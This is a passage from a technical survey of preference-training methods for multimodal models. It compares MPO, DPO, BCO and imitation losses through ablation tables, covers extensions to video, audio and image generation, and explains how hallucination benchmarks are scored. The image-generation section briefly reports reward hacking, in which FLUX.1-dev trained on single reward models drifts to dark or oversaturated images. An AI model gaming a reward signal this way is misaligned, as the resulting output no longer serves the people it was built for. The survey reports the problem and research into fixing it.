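Mistral's developers found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than the offline version. They consider it particularly important for preventing endless output, because any answer that falls into a loop automatically loses the comparison. A fixed dataset may contain no example of a loop that the model develops during training, but online sampling produces such examples, so the loss can penalise them.

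*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* follows the same order as InternVL3.5. NVIDIA's developers first applied MPO to image questions, labelling the model's answers by whether the outcome was correct, and then ran four stages of online training. In describing MPO, they mention the preference and quality losses but not the imitation loss. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), about a model from the Korean company Naver, describes only SFT and reinforcement learning, and includes human preferences among the goals of reinforcement learning.

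| Model | Stages after SFT | Main purpose of the preference training |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | MPO, GSPO | Correct reasoning about images |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | MPO, then online training on text, images, mixed media and text again | Correct answers about images |
| Ministral 3, instruction-following | Online DPO | Answers that people prefer |
| Ministral 3, reasoning | GRPO, online DPO | Answers that people prefer |
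| Apertus 1.5 8B | Checked rewards, online DPO, a short stage on written principles | Helpful answers |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Checked rewards, offline DPO, online DPO | Helpful answers |

The two orders conflict less than they seem to, because preference training serves a different purpose in each. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) proposes choosing the order according to what currently limits the model. A model that rarely reasons correctly needs training that helps it do so more often, as MPO does in InternVL3.5. If the model already reasons well but writes curt or awkward answers, it needs the kind of preference training that Apertus 1.5 and Ministral 3 receive at the end.

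Neither order guarantees stable output. After MPO and four online stages, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni could still fall into repetitive loops on unfamiliar tasks. Capping the length of its reasoning raised its MathVista score from 80.3 to 82.8. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* suggests that such gains may come partly from cutting these loops short.

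## Which part of a mixed loss does the work

Developers have adopted different parts of MPO. NVIDIA's description of the loss for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni leaves out the imitation loss, while the common text-only recipe leaves out the quality loss. The experiments behind MPO suggest that either choice can work, and that the full mixture is at most slightly better.

### Two routes to nearly the same score

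Wang, Chen and colleagues compared losses on M3CoT because, unlike most reasoning tests, it includes training questions of the same kind as its test questions. They built preference pairs from the 7,861 training questions and trained InternVL2-8B on those pairs with every combination of MPO's three loss terms. In the table, DPO is the preference loss, BCO is the quality loss, and SFT is the loss for imitating chosen answers.

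| Loss | Direct answers | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| SFT | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| BCO | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| DPO and SFT | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| BCO and SFT | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| DPO and BCO | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| All three (MPO) | 77.7 | 79.1 |

MPO has the highest chain-of-thought score, but DPO with SFT comes within 0.2 points of it and BCO alone within 0.7. A model can therefore reach almost the same accuracy using either imitation or the quality loss without the other. Adding the third term to any two raises the score by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance in single training runs.

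Both routes train against rejected answers and raise the probability of chosen answers if it starts to fall. The first route does this through imitation, and BCO does it through its threshold. Suppose both rewards have fallen, so that the chosen answer's reward is level with the threshold and the rejected answer's is 4 below it. BCO then raises the chosen reward with a weight of 0.5 and lowers the rejected one with a weight of 0.018, whereas DPO would use 0.018 for both. BCO's threshold eventually follows the rewards down, so the protection is temporary, but the M3CoT scores suggest that it can last for one epoch.

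SFT alone, which never uses the rejected answers, achieves about half of MPO's gain with a chain of thought. Using the rejected answers does not always help. The SPPO loss, which moves the chosen reward towards +½ and the rejected one towards −½, scored 67.4, below SFT. Its target margin of 1 between the two rewards may be too small for the model to learn much from each pair.

### What the imitation term repairs

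Adding SFT to DPO raises the chain-of-thought score by 6.2 points but the direct score by only 0.6. DPO had already taught the model which answers were right, and SFT mainly restored its ability to write out the reasoning. The gains are similarly uneven for other variants of DPO.

| Loss | Direct answers | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, with SFT added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 | 78.9 |
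| cDPO, which assumes that some labels are wrong | 76.2 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| RobustDPO, which corrects for wrong labels | 75.1 | 74.2 | 78.0 |
| DPO and cDPO together | 76.6 | 67.1 | 78.4 |
| TR-DPO, which keeps updating the reference model | 75.9 | 66.8 | not tested |

The direct scores differ by at most 1.5 points, whereas the chain-of-thought scores without SFT span 10 points. The differences between these losses affect long answers much more than short ones.

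Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that adding SFT improves chain-of-thought ability for every loss they extended. They measure this ability by the gap between the chain-of-thought score and the direct score, which can grow even when both scores fall. With cDPO, the gap grew from 0.6 to 2.7 points because the direct score fell by 4.6 points and the chain-of-thought score by only 2.6. With BCO, the chain-of-thought score did not change. SFT helps most when a loss has damaged long answers, and it can do harm when there is little damage to repair.

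The result for DPO and cDPO together is stranger than it looks. If cDPO assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, and m is the margin, its loss is

L(cDPO) = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

DPO is the special case in which ε is zero. Adding the two with equal weights, and with the same β, gives

L(DPO) + L(cDPO) = 2 [ −(1 − ε/2) log σ(m) − (ε/2) log σ(−m) ].

The combined loss is twice the cDPO loss with half the assumed error rate ε. The factor of 2 should matter little, because the optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels constant factors in the loss. The combined loss should therefore score between DPO's 72.7 and cDPO's 76.8, but it scored 67.1. Either the result depends erratically on ε, or two nearly identical runs can differ by five points or more. In both cases, DPO's 72.7 is an unreliable baseline, and a second run might have scored several points higher or lower.

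### Whether the reference model has to stay frozen

TR-DPO copies the current model into the reference model every few steps. Wang, Chen and colleagues take TR-DPO's low chain-of-thought score as evidence that the reference model should stay frozen during training.

The DPO formula suggests why a moving reference is risky. As a pair's margin grows from 0 to 5, its gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.007. Updating the reference resets the margin to zero and the weight to 0.5, so DPO starts pushing the same two answers apart again. TR-DPO in effect applies more DPO, which would be expected to worsen any damage to long answers. The team did not test TR-DPO with SFT or BCO, so the result shows that a moving reference is dangerous for DPO alone but doesn't establish whether DPO combined with either loss needs a frozen one.

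Yu and colleagues found the opposite. Three rounds of DPO, with the reference updated between rounds, scored better than a single round. They updated the reference only twice, each time after training on a separate part of the data. Compared with Wang, Chen and colleagues, they used a fifth of the learning rate (10⁻⁶) and five times the β (0.5). The lower learning rate and higher β both keep the model closer to each reference.

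Wang, Chen and colleagues also cite ORPO, which combines imitation with a comparison of the two answers and has no reference model. It scored 73.9 with a chain of thought, below most of the other mixtures but above DPO alone. Its direct score of 66.6 was barely above SFT's, which suggests that the model learned little from the comparison term. ORPO differs from DPO both in its formula and in lacking a reference model, so either difference could be the cause.

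### Sensitivity to the learning rate and the weights

The team used one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, for all ten published algorithms. The best result in their learning-rate experiment was 19.6 points above the untrained model. If that gain is measured from the untrained model's direct score, the result is 78.9, which matches DPO with SFT in the main comparison and not MPO. The team may therefore have tuned the rate on DPO with SFT, but both losses include imitation.

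A learning rate that suits a mixed loss may be too high for DPO alone. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested several learning rates on a 3-billion-parameter language model with an image encoder and found that DPO needs much lower ones than SFT. If the same is true of InternVL2-8B, a shared rate cannot have been best for both, and the comparison may underrate DPO, SFT or both. Yu and colleagues' final recipe has no imitation term, but it still improved the model when used with their checklist labels. They found that a β of 0.5 worked best and say it kept chosen answers likely.

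When Wang, Chen and colleagues cut the weight on imitation from 1 to 0.01, the model again did worse with a chain of thought than without one. This fits the idea that imitation protects long answers, and it shows that a very small weight is not enough.

In text-only chat, a much smaller weight can be best. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five weights between 0.01 and 0.5 and got the best result on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat answers, at 0.03. That is about a thirtieth of MPO's weight. The comparison assumes that the experiment averaged the imitation loss over tokens, as MPO does. It probably did, although the published formula sums the loss over the whole answer. At a weight of 0.5, the imitation term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, which is 0.693. The unweighted loss was therefore about 1.4, far too small for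 a sum over a typical chat answer.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives a reason to keep the imitation weight low. DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so an imitation weight large enough to correct DPO fully eventually dominates training and increases the risk of overfitting. Chat training may need less protection than mathematics, because a chat prompt has many good answers and the chosen one is only an example, whereas losing the chosen solution to a mathematics problem is more likely to mean losing the correct one.

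### The full dataset

Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained InternVL2-8B on all of MMPR with three of the mixtures. CRPE is another hallucination test, and MathVision is a harder set of mathematical problems than MathVista.

| Test | Before | DPO and SFT | BCO and SFT | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT | 59.3 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| MathVista | 58.3 | 66.4 | 66.1 | 67.0 |
| MathVision | 20.4 | 23.4 | 18.8 | 25.7 |
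| MMVet | 54.2 | 58.3 | 55.5 | 56.2 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 73.2 | 74.1 | 78.6 | 76.7 |
| POPE | 86.9 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| CRPE | 75.0 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| MMHal-Bench | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The MPO paper describes MPO as better overall, but MPO scores highest outright on only two of the eight tests, MathVista and MathVision. DPO with SFT scores higher than MPO on M3CoT and on MMVet, where the gap is 2.1 points. Averaged over the seven tests with percentage scores, MPO leads DPO with SFT by 0.4 points, and excluding MathVision reduces that lead to less than 0.1 points.

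MathVision is also where BCO with SFT scored below the untrained model, although it did well on almost every other benchmark. BCO may have a weakness on hard mathematics that the DPO term corrects, or the run may have been unlucky. The team did not train BCO alone on the full dataset, so the second of the two routes on M3CoT has not been tested on other kinds of question.

Changes to the data could matter as much as changes to the loss. Without the MMPR answers that begin with a description of the image or background knowledge, MPO's score on LLaVA-Bench fell from 76.7 to 71.4. This drop is larger than the difference between any two of the loss mixtures on that test.

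### MPO against SFT on the same answers

Song and colleagues argue that research on preference training, including the work on MPO, is unfair to SFT because it usually compares a trained model with the same model before training. But Wang, Chen and colleagues did run one fairer comparison, in which they fine-tuned InternVL2-8B on MMPR's chosen answers alone.

| Test | SFT, direct | MPO, direct | SFT, chain of thought | MPO, chain of thought |
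|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT | 63.9 | 77.2 | 67.8 | 79.2 |
| MathVista | 62.7 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 67.0 |
| MMVet | 54.7 | 55.1 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| POPE | 86.5 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 88.1 |

MPO did better than SFT in every case, but the share of MPO's gain that SFT can reproduce just by imitating good solutions varies greatly. With a chain of thought, SFT achieves 73% of MPO's improvement on MathVista (the benchmark MPO is best known for), 49% on M3CoT and 21% on POPE. On MMVet, SFT made the model slightly worse.

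Outside M3CoT, MPO beats SFT by an average of 0.9 points with direct answers and 3.1 with a chain of thought. Rejected answers therefore seem most useful for long outputs, where the model has more chances to make a mistake. They also account for MPO's improvement on text-only tests, since SFT barely changed the average.

### Later ablations by other teams

Song and colleagues offer the closest independent test. They joined a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model to an image encoder, then trained the combined model on general instructions and afterwards on 20,000 MMPR pairs with one of three losses. The scores are averages over 16 tests in four groups.

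| Loss | All tests | General questions | Text and charts | Visual detail | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.4 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 56.4 | 52.4 |
| DPO | 61.0 | 70.0 | 62.6 | 58.4 | 53.0 |
| MPO | 61.5 | 70.2 | 62.2 | 59.6 | 54.0 |

DPO alone achieved about three-quarters of MPO's advantage over SFT. MPO's extra loss terms helped with visual detail and knowledge but not with text and charts. The team also tested the image encoder on its own, measuring how well its features identified objects in photographs. DPO and MPO scored about the same (50.5% and 50.2%), both ahead of SFT (48.5%).

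In Song and colleagues' experiment, DPO shows no sign of the collapse that Wang, Chen and colleagues saw. But Song and colleagues used far fewer pairs, and many of their tests, such as reading charts, need only short answers, so DPO was less likely to fail. The experiment is good evidence that contrast produces most of the gain when output stays stable, but weak evidence about what keeps it stable.

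Their data also suggest that imitating unfamiliar answers can hurt the model. They increased the proportion of pairs that were longer than 100 words or contained special reasoning markers, which were rare in the model's earlier training. As the proportion rose to 80%, the average score after SFT fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while the score after DPO held steady. But when they kept only chosen answers under 30 words, DPO's lead over SFT shrank from 1.9 points to 0.8. They did not test MPO under either condition, so it is unclear whether its imitation term would cause a similar drop on unfamiliar answers.

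Yu and colleagues tested a version of MPO with two terms, DPO and imitation, on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. Imitation made training steadier but lowered the results in most domains, which they attribute to overfitting on easy examples. Counting was an exception. The untrained model tended to state a total before counting the objects, and imitating better answers helped correct this habit. When they trained on MMPR, whose answers come from InternVL models, SFT followed by DPO was more stable than either DPO alone or the mixture. They judged stability by the training loss and the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly, not by the quality of its answers.

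*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studies a text-only system, shows most clearly what happens to the chosen answers themselves. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries on TikTok. Over 10,000 steps, the average log-probability of chosen rewrites fell from −20 to −100 under DPO but rose to −10 under MPO. The rewrites' average reward started at 1.60 and reached 1.83 with SFT, 1.89 with DPO and 1.93 with MPO. DPO therefore achieved nearly 90% of MPO's gain even though the chosen rewrites became less likely. The system cuts off rewrites at 30 tokens, which leaves little room for the repetition that ruined InternVL2-8B's longer answers.

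These results are hard to combine because the losses called MPO differ widely in how strongly they weight imitation. For a 300-token answer at the start of training, the imitation term in the original MPO pushes up the probability of the chosen answer one-twelfth as strongly as the DPO term does. Wen and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues for their MMPR runs, write their losses without dividing by length. As written, the imitation term in those losses pushes twice as strongly as the DPO term.

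Other reports compare MPO only with SFT. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) reports that a 38-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 60.6 with MPO and 54.6 with SFT on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025) credits MPO with gains of about one point on several tests for a 2-billion-parameter model designed for phones. Neither comparison shows how much of the gain comes from imitation, contrast or the quality loss. The Skywork experiments also show that combining all three terms does not guarantee stability. With a less selective threshold for preference learning, the model's MMMU score peaked at 73.6 after 750 steps and fell to 68.9 by step 2,420.

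### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive comparison would train the same model on the same pairs with each of four losses: DPO plus SFT, BCO alone, MPO, and an asymmetric loss such as ACPO. Each loss would get the same number of trial runs to choose its learning rate, β and weights, using questions that are not in the final tests. The researchers would then repeat the best version of each with several random seeds. They would need to score direct and chain-of-thought answers separately, count the unusable ones, and track the probability of the chosen answers.

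If BCO alone matched MPO across seeds, developers could drop imitation and would no longer need chosen answers worth copying. If DPO with SFT matched MPO, they could drop the quality loss and its moving threshold. If the asymmetric loss matched MPO, that would suggest that the balance between the two answers matters more than which term changes it. Running the comparison once with the model's own answers and once with another model's would test whether imitation becomes harmful when the text is unfamiliar. The experiment should also include plain DPO with its own learning rate, because part of the mixture's advantage may come from working at a rate that is too high for DPO alone.

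## Whether the methods carry over to video, speech and image generation

Of the remedies tested on single images, contrasting two inputs for the same answer has carried over best. Researchers have adapted mDPO's image term to video frames and soundtracks, reducing hallucination in both. Imitation also steadies training on long video captions, although imitating the model's own chosen captions did not help. The evidence on image generation is thinner and less favourable to offline training. In a diagnostic study of a model that both interprets and generates images, DPO did not improve the generated images. Pref-GRPO, which trains online, has been more successful.

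### Video

A video model usually receives a sample of frames, so it can put events in the wrong order as well as make mistakes about what appears, such as inventing an object. A rejected answer may contain either kind of error. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Long-Form Video Understanding* (2025) pairs answers grounded in the right moments of a video with answers that are not. *TEMPLE* (2025) builds its pairs from a model's answers to corrupted videos and places preference training before SFT.

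An early method, Hound-DPO, applied ordinary DPO to answers about videos. *VistaDPO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares Hound-DPO with its own method on Video-LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model. One of the tests used, VideoHallucer, pairs a basic question about something in the video with a question about something invented. Another, EventHallusion, contains questions about events.

| Training | Basic questions | Invented content | Both questions right | EventHallusion |
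|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 | 45.9 |
| Hound-DPO | 83.4 | 43.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 |
| DPO on VistaDPO's pairs | 95.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 | not reported |
| VistaDPO | 98.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 67.2 |

Hound-DPO taught the model to reject more invented content, but the model also got more basic questions wrong. Ordinary DPO on VistaDPO's preference pairs did not have this side effect, so DPO itself was probably not the cause. These preference pairs also account for more than half of VistaDPO's total gain in the share of question pairs answered correctly. Annotators made the preference pairs by hand from 3,878 videos, marking the relevant times and objects.

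VistaDPO adds input contrasts for the whole video, a clip and an object within a frame. Each contrast should take the same form as mDPO's image term, with a rejected video, clip or frame in place of the rejected image. The published formula instead pairs the rejected video with the rejected answer. This may be a misprint, because the accompanying text lists only the chosen answer as an input. If the code follows the formula, differences in wording between the two answers can widen the margin, so the contrast no longer isolates the effect of the video.

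Huang, Chen and colleagues also tried several kinds of rejected input at each level. The table shows overall accuracy on hallucination questions.

| Rejected input | Whole video | Clip | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 54.3 | 53.1 | 54.3 |
| Black frames | 50.2 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| Half the frames masked | 52.1 | 62.6 | – |
| Frames in reverse order | 67.2 | 61.1 | – |
| Segment without the event | – | 64.8 | – |
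| Key object masked | – | – | 64.3 |
| Key object moved | – | – | 66.0 |

The pattern matches mDPO's results with cropped photographs. A reversed video has the same objects, colours and setting as the original, so the model has to use frame order to tell them apart. VistaDPO describes drawing the rejected video at random, but its score with reversed videos is identical to its main EventHallusion result, so the final model may have used reversal.

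Some descriptions, such as "A woman is cooking", stay true when the video is reversed, so the loss would teach the model to doubt a correct answer. A model might also learn to recognise backward motion without following events, but one test counts against this. When the researchers reversed the test videos and changed the correct answers to match, VistaDPO lost little accuracy, while the untrained model and Hound-DPO lost much more.

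*CounterVid* (2026) replaces simple edits with generated videos that show a different action or order of events. Its loss, MixDPO, compares two answers to the same video and two videos for the same answer. Changing the action or order should avoid penalising answers that remain true, but if only the rejected videos are synthetic, a model could learn to detect signs of generation.

Preference training on a narrow video task need not harm broader skills. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained three models to describe limb movements, using graded preferences instead of a choice between better and worse. The models' accuracy on Video-MME, a general video test, rose by 0.69 to 1.25 points. These gains are small, but all three models beat their DPO-trained counterparts on short, medium and long videos.

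### Repeated rounds on long captions

Most of these video experiments report accuracy scores, which can hide broken output. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) offer better evidence about stability in *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to describe both the pictures and the sound in a video, and after SFT its captions had a repetition rate of 36%.

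The model wrote pairs of captions, and a language model checked them against a list of events in the video. The caption with fewer missing or invented events generally became the chosen one, and the team also took repetition into account. After every 1,000 steps, they updated the reference model and collected new pairs. They compared three losses over several rounds:

- DPO alone improved the captions fastest but soon produced a lot of unnatural text.
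- DPO with imitation of the chosen captions had the same problem and improved the captions less.
- DPO with imitation of reference captions from the SFT data, at a weight of 0.1, stayed stable for longer.

The second result suggests that MPO may be at risk too, because it also imitates chosen answers. When a model writes the chosen captions itself, imitating them can reinforce its odd habits as well as its good ones. The reference captions provide a fixed standard of normal language. MPO usually runs for only one epoch, so the problem may not have time to develop.

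Even the third loss only delayed the rise in unnatural captions, which made up 2.1% of the output after six rounds and 12.0% after seven. Tang and colleagues noticed that benchmark scores could stay high even after such captions appeared. They therefore used the model from round six to write new captions, removed the unnatural ones, and fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on the remaining 180,000. This "rebirth tuning" brought the rate of unnatural captions back to zero.

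After one more round of preference training, the repetition rate was 1.4%, and the combined rate of missing and invented events had fallen from 53.6% after SFT to 13.7%. Preference training can therefore help reduce repetition as well as cause it, provided that the pairs penalise repetition and the developer stops training before the model drifts too far. A later version of the work, *video-SALMONN 2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), kept the repeated rounds and the reference captions but dropped rebirth tuning. It reports a 28% reduction in caption errors.

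### Sound and speech

Models that process sound as well as pictures tend to neglect the sound. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models on 1,000 examples in which the text, image and audio each pointed to a different answer. Eight models followed the image more than half the time, and the other two slightly favoured the text. All ten followed the audio in less than 21% of cases, whereas an even split would be 33%. The models had to say what each example was mainly about, so following the image was not an error. The test measures which input a model favours, not how often that preference causes errors.

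*Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) shows that this preference for video over sound can cause mistakes. For example, a model may report a siren when it sees a silent police car. Giving a model more video frames lowered its accuracy on questions about sound from 76.8% to 74.0%, while adding sound to questions about the picture raised accuracy from 61.5% to 77.2%.

*OmniDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends mDPO's contrast to both video and sound. It adds two terms to the DPO loss, one comparing the original video with a noisy copy and the other doing the same for the soundtrack. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Omni on questions where sound could mislead the model about the picture, or the reverse. The last column comes from a separate test and shows how often the model correctly answered that a sound was absent.

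| Training | Questions about the picture | Questions about sound | Absent sounds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 67.6 | 78.0 |
| DPO on answers only | 71.7 | 68.7 | 79.5 |
| Video term only | 82.4 | 66.3 | 63.0 |
| Audio term only | 80.9 | 76.7 | 82.5 |
| OmniDPO (DPO and both terms) | 84.4 | 77.5 | 83.5 |

The video term made the model much worse at rejecting absent sounds. Training a model to depend on one input can therefore make it rely more on that input when answering questions about another. Training on both contrasts avoided this problem here, but single-image experiments cannot reveal it.

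Baid and colleagues argue that noise is too weak a contrast, because a noisy soundtrack still matches the video. They instead replace the soundtrack with one from another clip. Their method is called audio-contrastive preference optimisation, and its acronym, ACPO, is the same as that of the unrelated method for limiting the push against rejected answers. If v is the video, a the original soundtrack and a′ the replacement, it uses two kinds of comparison:

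L(attribution) = −log σ(r(v, a′, description of the new sound) − r(v, a′, description of the picture))

L(sensitivity) = −log σ(r(v, a, original caption) − r(v, a′, original caption)).

The attribution loss applies when the instruction asks what can be heard. Swapping the soundtrack prevents the model from inferring the right description from the picture alone. But a model could still lower this loss by using more words about sound, regardless of the audio. The sensitivity loss prevents this because the caption is the same on both sides of the comparison. However, training on the sensitivity loss alone made the model worse at questions about the picture than it was before training.

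With 5,000 clips, the method raised Video-LLaMA2's accuracy on questions about sound from 74.0% to 79.9%, compared with 76.0% for DPO and 78.4% for OmniDPO. The team updated only the layer connecting the audio encoder to the language model. They also trained on some of OmniDPO's pairs, so the lead over OmniDPO reflects both a new contrast and training data that builds on OmniDPO's.

Part of the improvement on yes-or-no questions may come from answering "yes" less often. Qwen2.5-Omni answered "yes" to 81% of questions about sound before OmniDPO training and 67% after it, when only half the correct answers were "yes". This explanation fits Baid and colleagues' captioning results less well. When the soundtrack did not match the video, their method raised the CIDEr score of sound descriptions from 13.1 to 30.6. For a video of frogs with a soundtrack of a woman speaking and a cat meowing, their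 model described the actual sounds, while the other models described croaking. Descriptions of the picture became slightly worse on one of the two measures.

These tests mostly check whether an object or sound is present, so they offer little evidence about understanding spoken language. They also don't show whether the contrasts help with long reasoning. In *video-SALMONN-o1*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a model to reason about video and sound using a form of DPO that compares individual reasoning steps.

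### Models that both interpret and generate images

Janus-Pro uses one language model both to answer questions about images and to generate them. It produces an image as a 24 × 24 grid of 576 tokens, each chosen from 16,384 visual codes. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (Rao and Rachuri, 2026) tested whether DPO could improve both abilities at once in the 1B and 7B versions. The study used 1,300 pairs of answers about images and 288 pairs of images. In each image pair, the chosen image was a real photograph and the rejected one was Janus-Pro's output for the same caption.

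Conflict between the tasks was measured using the gradients of the two DPO losses with respect to the shared parameters, g(U) for understanding and g(G) for generation. The cosine of the angle between them shows whether they point in opposing directions, and the ratio ‖g(U)‖ / ‖g(G)‖ compares their sizes. In the 7B model the average cosine was almost exactly zero, so on average the gradients did not oppose each other, but the generation gradient was about 14 times as large as the understanding gradient.

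Rao and Rachuri attribute the imbalance mainly to length. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens. A typical answer has 30 to 100 tokens, while an image has 576, about nine times as many as an average answer of 65. The gradient would be nine times as large only if the tokens' gradients all pointed the same way. If they were unrelated, it would be about three times as large, so length alone cannot explain the whole gap. Two answers to the same question also share many words, whose gradients cancel, while a photograph and a generated image may share few tokens.

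The harm probably comes from the optimiser, because when two gradients are at right angles, adding the larger one does not remove the smaller. Rao and Rachuri capped the total size of each gradient and used AdamW, which takes smaller steps where gradients have recently been large. Both the cap and AdamW can shrink the part of the update that improves understanding.

The study tested several ways of combining the understanding and image generation tasks. PCGrad removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes the other's, while the balanced methods give understanding about 93% of the weight. The table shows understanding scores on a scale from 0 to 6 and CLIPScore, which measures how well a generated image matches its caption.

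| Training | Understanding, 7B | CLIPScore, 7B | Understanding, 1B | CLIPScore, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 26.87 | 2.57 | 25.10 |
| Understanding only | 2.75 | 26.82 | 2.95 | 24.85 |
| Generation only | 2.50 | 26.74 | 2.56 | 24.13 |
| Both, equal weights | 2.49 | 26.93 | 2.71 | 24.64 |
| Both, PCGrad | 2.51 | 26.72 | 2.70 | 24.62 |
| Both, balanced by gradient size | 2.50 | 27.02 | 2.75 | 24.39 |
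| Both, balanced by length | 2.53 | 26.69 | 2.74 | 24.41 |

No method significantly improved the 7B model's images, and every method made the 1B model's images worse. Training on understanding alone was the only clear success, though longer answers account for 42% of the 7B model's gain. Averaging two separately trained sets of weights did not help. Switching between the two sets by task kept the gain in understanding, but only because the tasks no longer shared the trained weights.

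Rao and Rachuri's results only weakly support their claim that the difference in gradient size is the dominant cause of interference. If it were, correcting it should restore most of the lost gain in understanding. At 7B, balancing by length recovered only 0.04 of the 0.26 points. At 1B, where the generation gradient was 11 times as large, equal weights still preserved 0.15 of the 0.38 points.

The failure on images has a different cause, since it also occurred without the other task. The generation loss ended at 0.691, barely below its starting value of 0.693. Rao and Rachuri suspect that an image's quality depends on all its tokens together, so individual tokens carry almost no usable preference signal. Their gradient measurements suggest a related problem, which is that different image pairs push the model in almost unrelated directions. The average cosine between their gradients was only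 0.006, compared with 0.040 for pairs of answers. More varied data might reveal a common direction. The study used at most 288 image pairs and one model family, so it is not strong evidence that offline DPO fails for image tokens in general.

*Reg-DPO* (2025) applies offline DPO to video generators and adds an SFT term to the loss. The same combination of DPO and SFT reduced broken output in InternVL2-8B.

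### Win rates instead of scores in image generation

FLUX.1-dev generates an image by gradually removing noise, not by choosing tokens. Developers can still train it with GRPO by adding randomness to the noise-removal steps and scoring the finished images, but this can lead to reward hacking. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training with one reward model, UnifiedReward, made images unnaturally dark, while training with another, HPSv2, made them garishly oversaturated after about 160 steps.

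They blame what they call an illusory advantage. If a group's scores are nearly identical, GRPO's division by their standard deviation turns tiny differences into large updates. Pref-GRPO instead has a judging model compare every pair of images in the group. An image's reward is its win rate:

w = number of comparisons won / (G − 1), where G is the number of images in the group.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that win rates help because they are more spread out than scores. But Pref-GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation, which cancels any difference in spread. A hypothetical group of four images shows what does change, assuming that the judge ranks them in the same order as their scores do.

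| Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 3.11 | −0.57 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 3.12 | −0.32 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| 3.20 | +1.70 | 1 | +1.34 |

Win rates limit the influence of one unusually high score, which may reflect a quirk of the reward model, but the algorithm can still amplify trivial differences. Four almost identical images would get the same advantages as four very different ones if the judge ranked them consistently.

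In a control experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues separated the effect of win rates from that of the judge by converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates without changing the reward model. They tested the results on two benchmarks of how closely images follow instructions, their own UniGenBench and the existing GenEval.

| Training of FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 |
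| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward, win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Converting the scores to win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, which supports the claim that relative rewards make training steadier. But it added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench, while Pref-GRPO's full lead over score-based training was 5.8 points. Most of that lead therefore comes from using a different judge that was designed to compare images directly. Pref-GRPO still scored 67.92 when the researchers reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random. For groups of eight images, the comparisons increased the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

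## How the claimed gains are measured

Liu, Xiong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before any preference training, hallucinated in 14.1% of its Object HalBench responses, while Zou, Deng and colleagues found a rate of 40.7% with nominally the same model and test. This gap is far larger than the gains that either team reports for the model, and presumably comes from details such as the prompt, the length limit or the program that picks out the objects. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor guide to which method works better. Xu, Turki and colleagues warn that even in their own experiments on preference training for Apertus 1.5, scores are comparable only within a single table, because the experiments used intermediate checkpoints and earlier versions of the tests.

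Comparisons within one paper avoid this problem, but they still depend on what the test rewards, how many questions it has and how fairly the researchers treated the baseline.

### How each test is scored

Object HalBench and the descriptive part of AMBER ask a model to describe an image, then compare the objects it names with a list of what the image contains. Both build on CHAIR, an older test that uses photographs from the COCO dataset, in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. CHAIR produces two rates:

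per mention = mentions of absent objects / all mentions of objects

per response = responses that mention an absent object / all responses.

Repeating real objects can lower the share of object mentions that are wrong. If a caption names three real objects and one invented one, 25% of its mentions are wrong. If it then mentions each real object again, the rate falls to 14%, although the caption contains the same error. AMBER also reports coverage, which the standard Object HalBench scores do not measure.

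POPE uses 500 COCO photographs and yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is present. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions. The other half are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Papers report either accuracy or F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model detects.

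For MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 against a reference answer and a list of objects in the image. An answer that scores below 3 counts as a hallucination.

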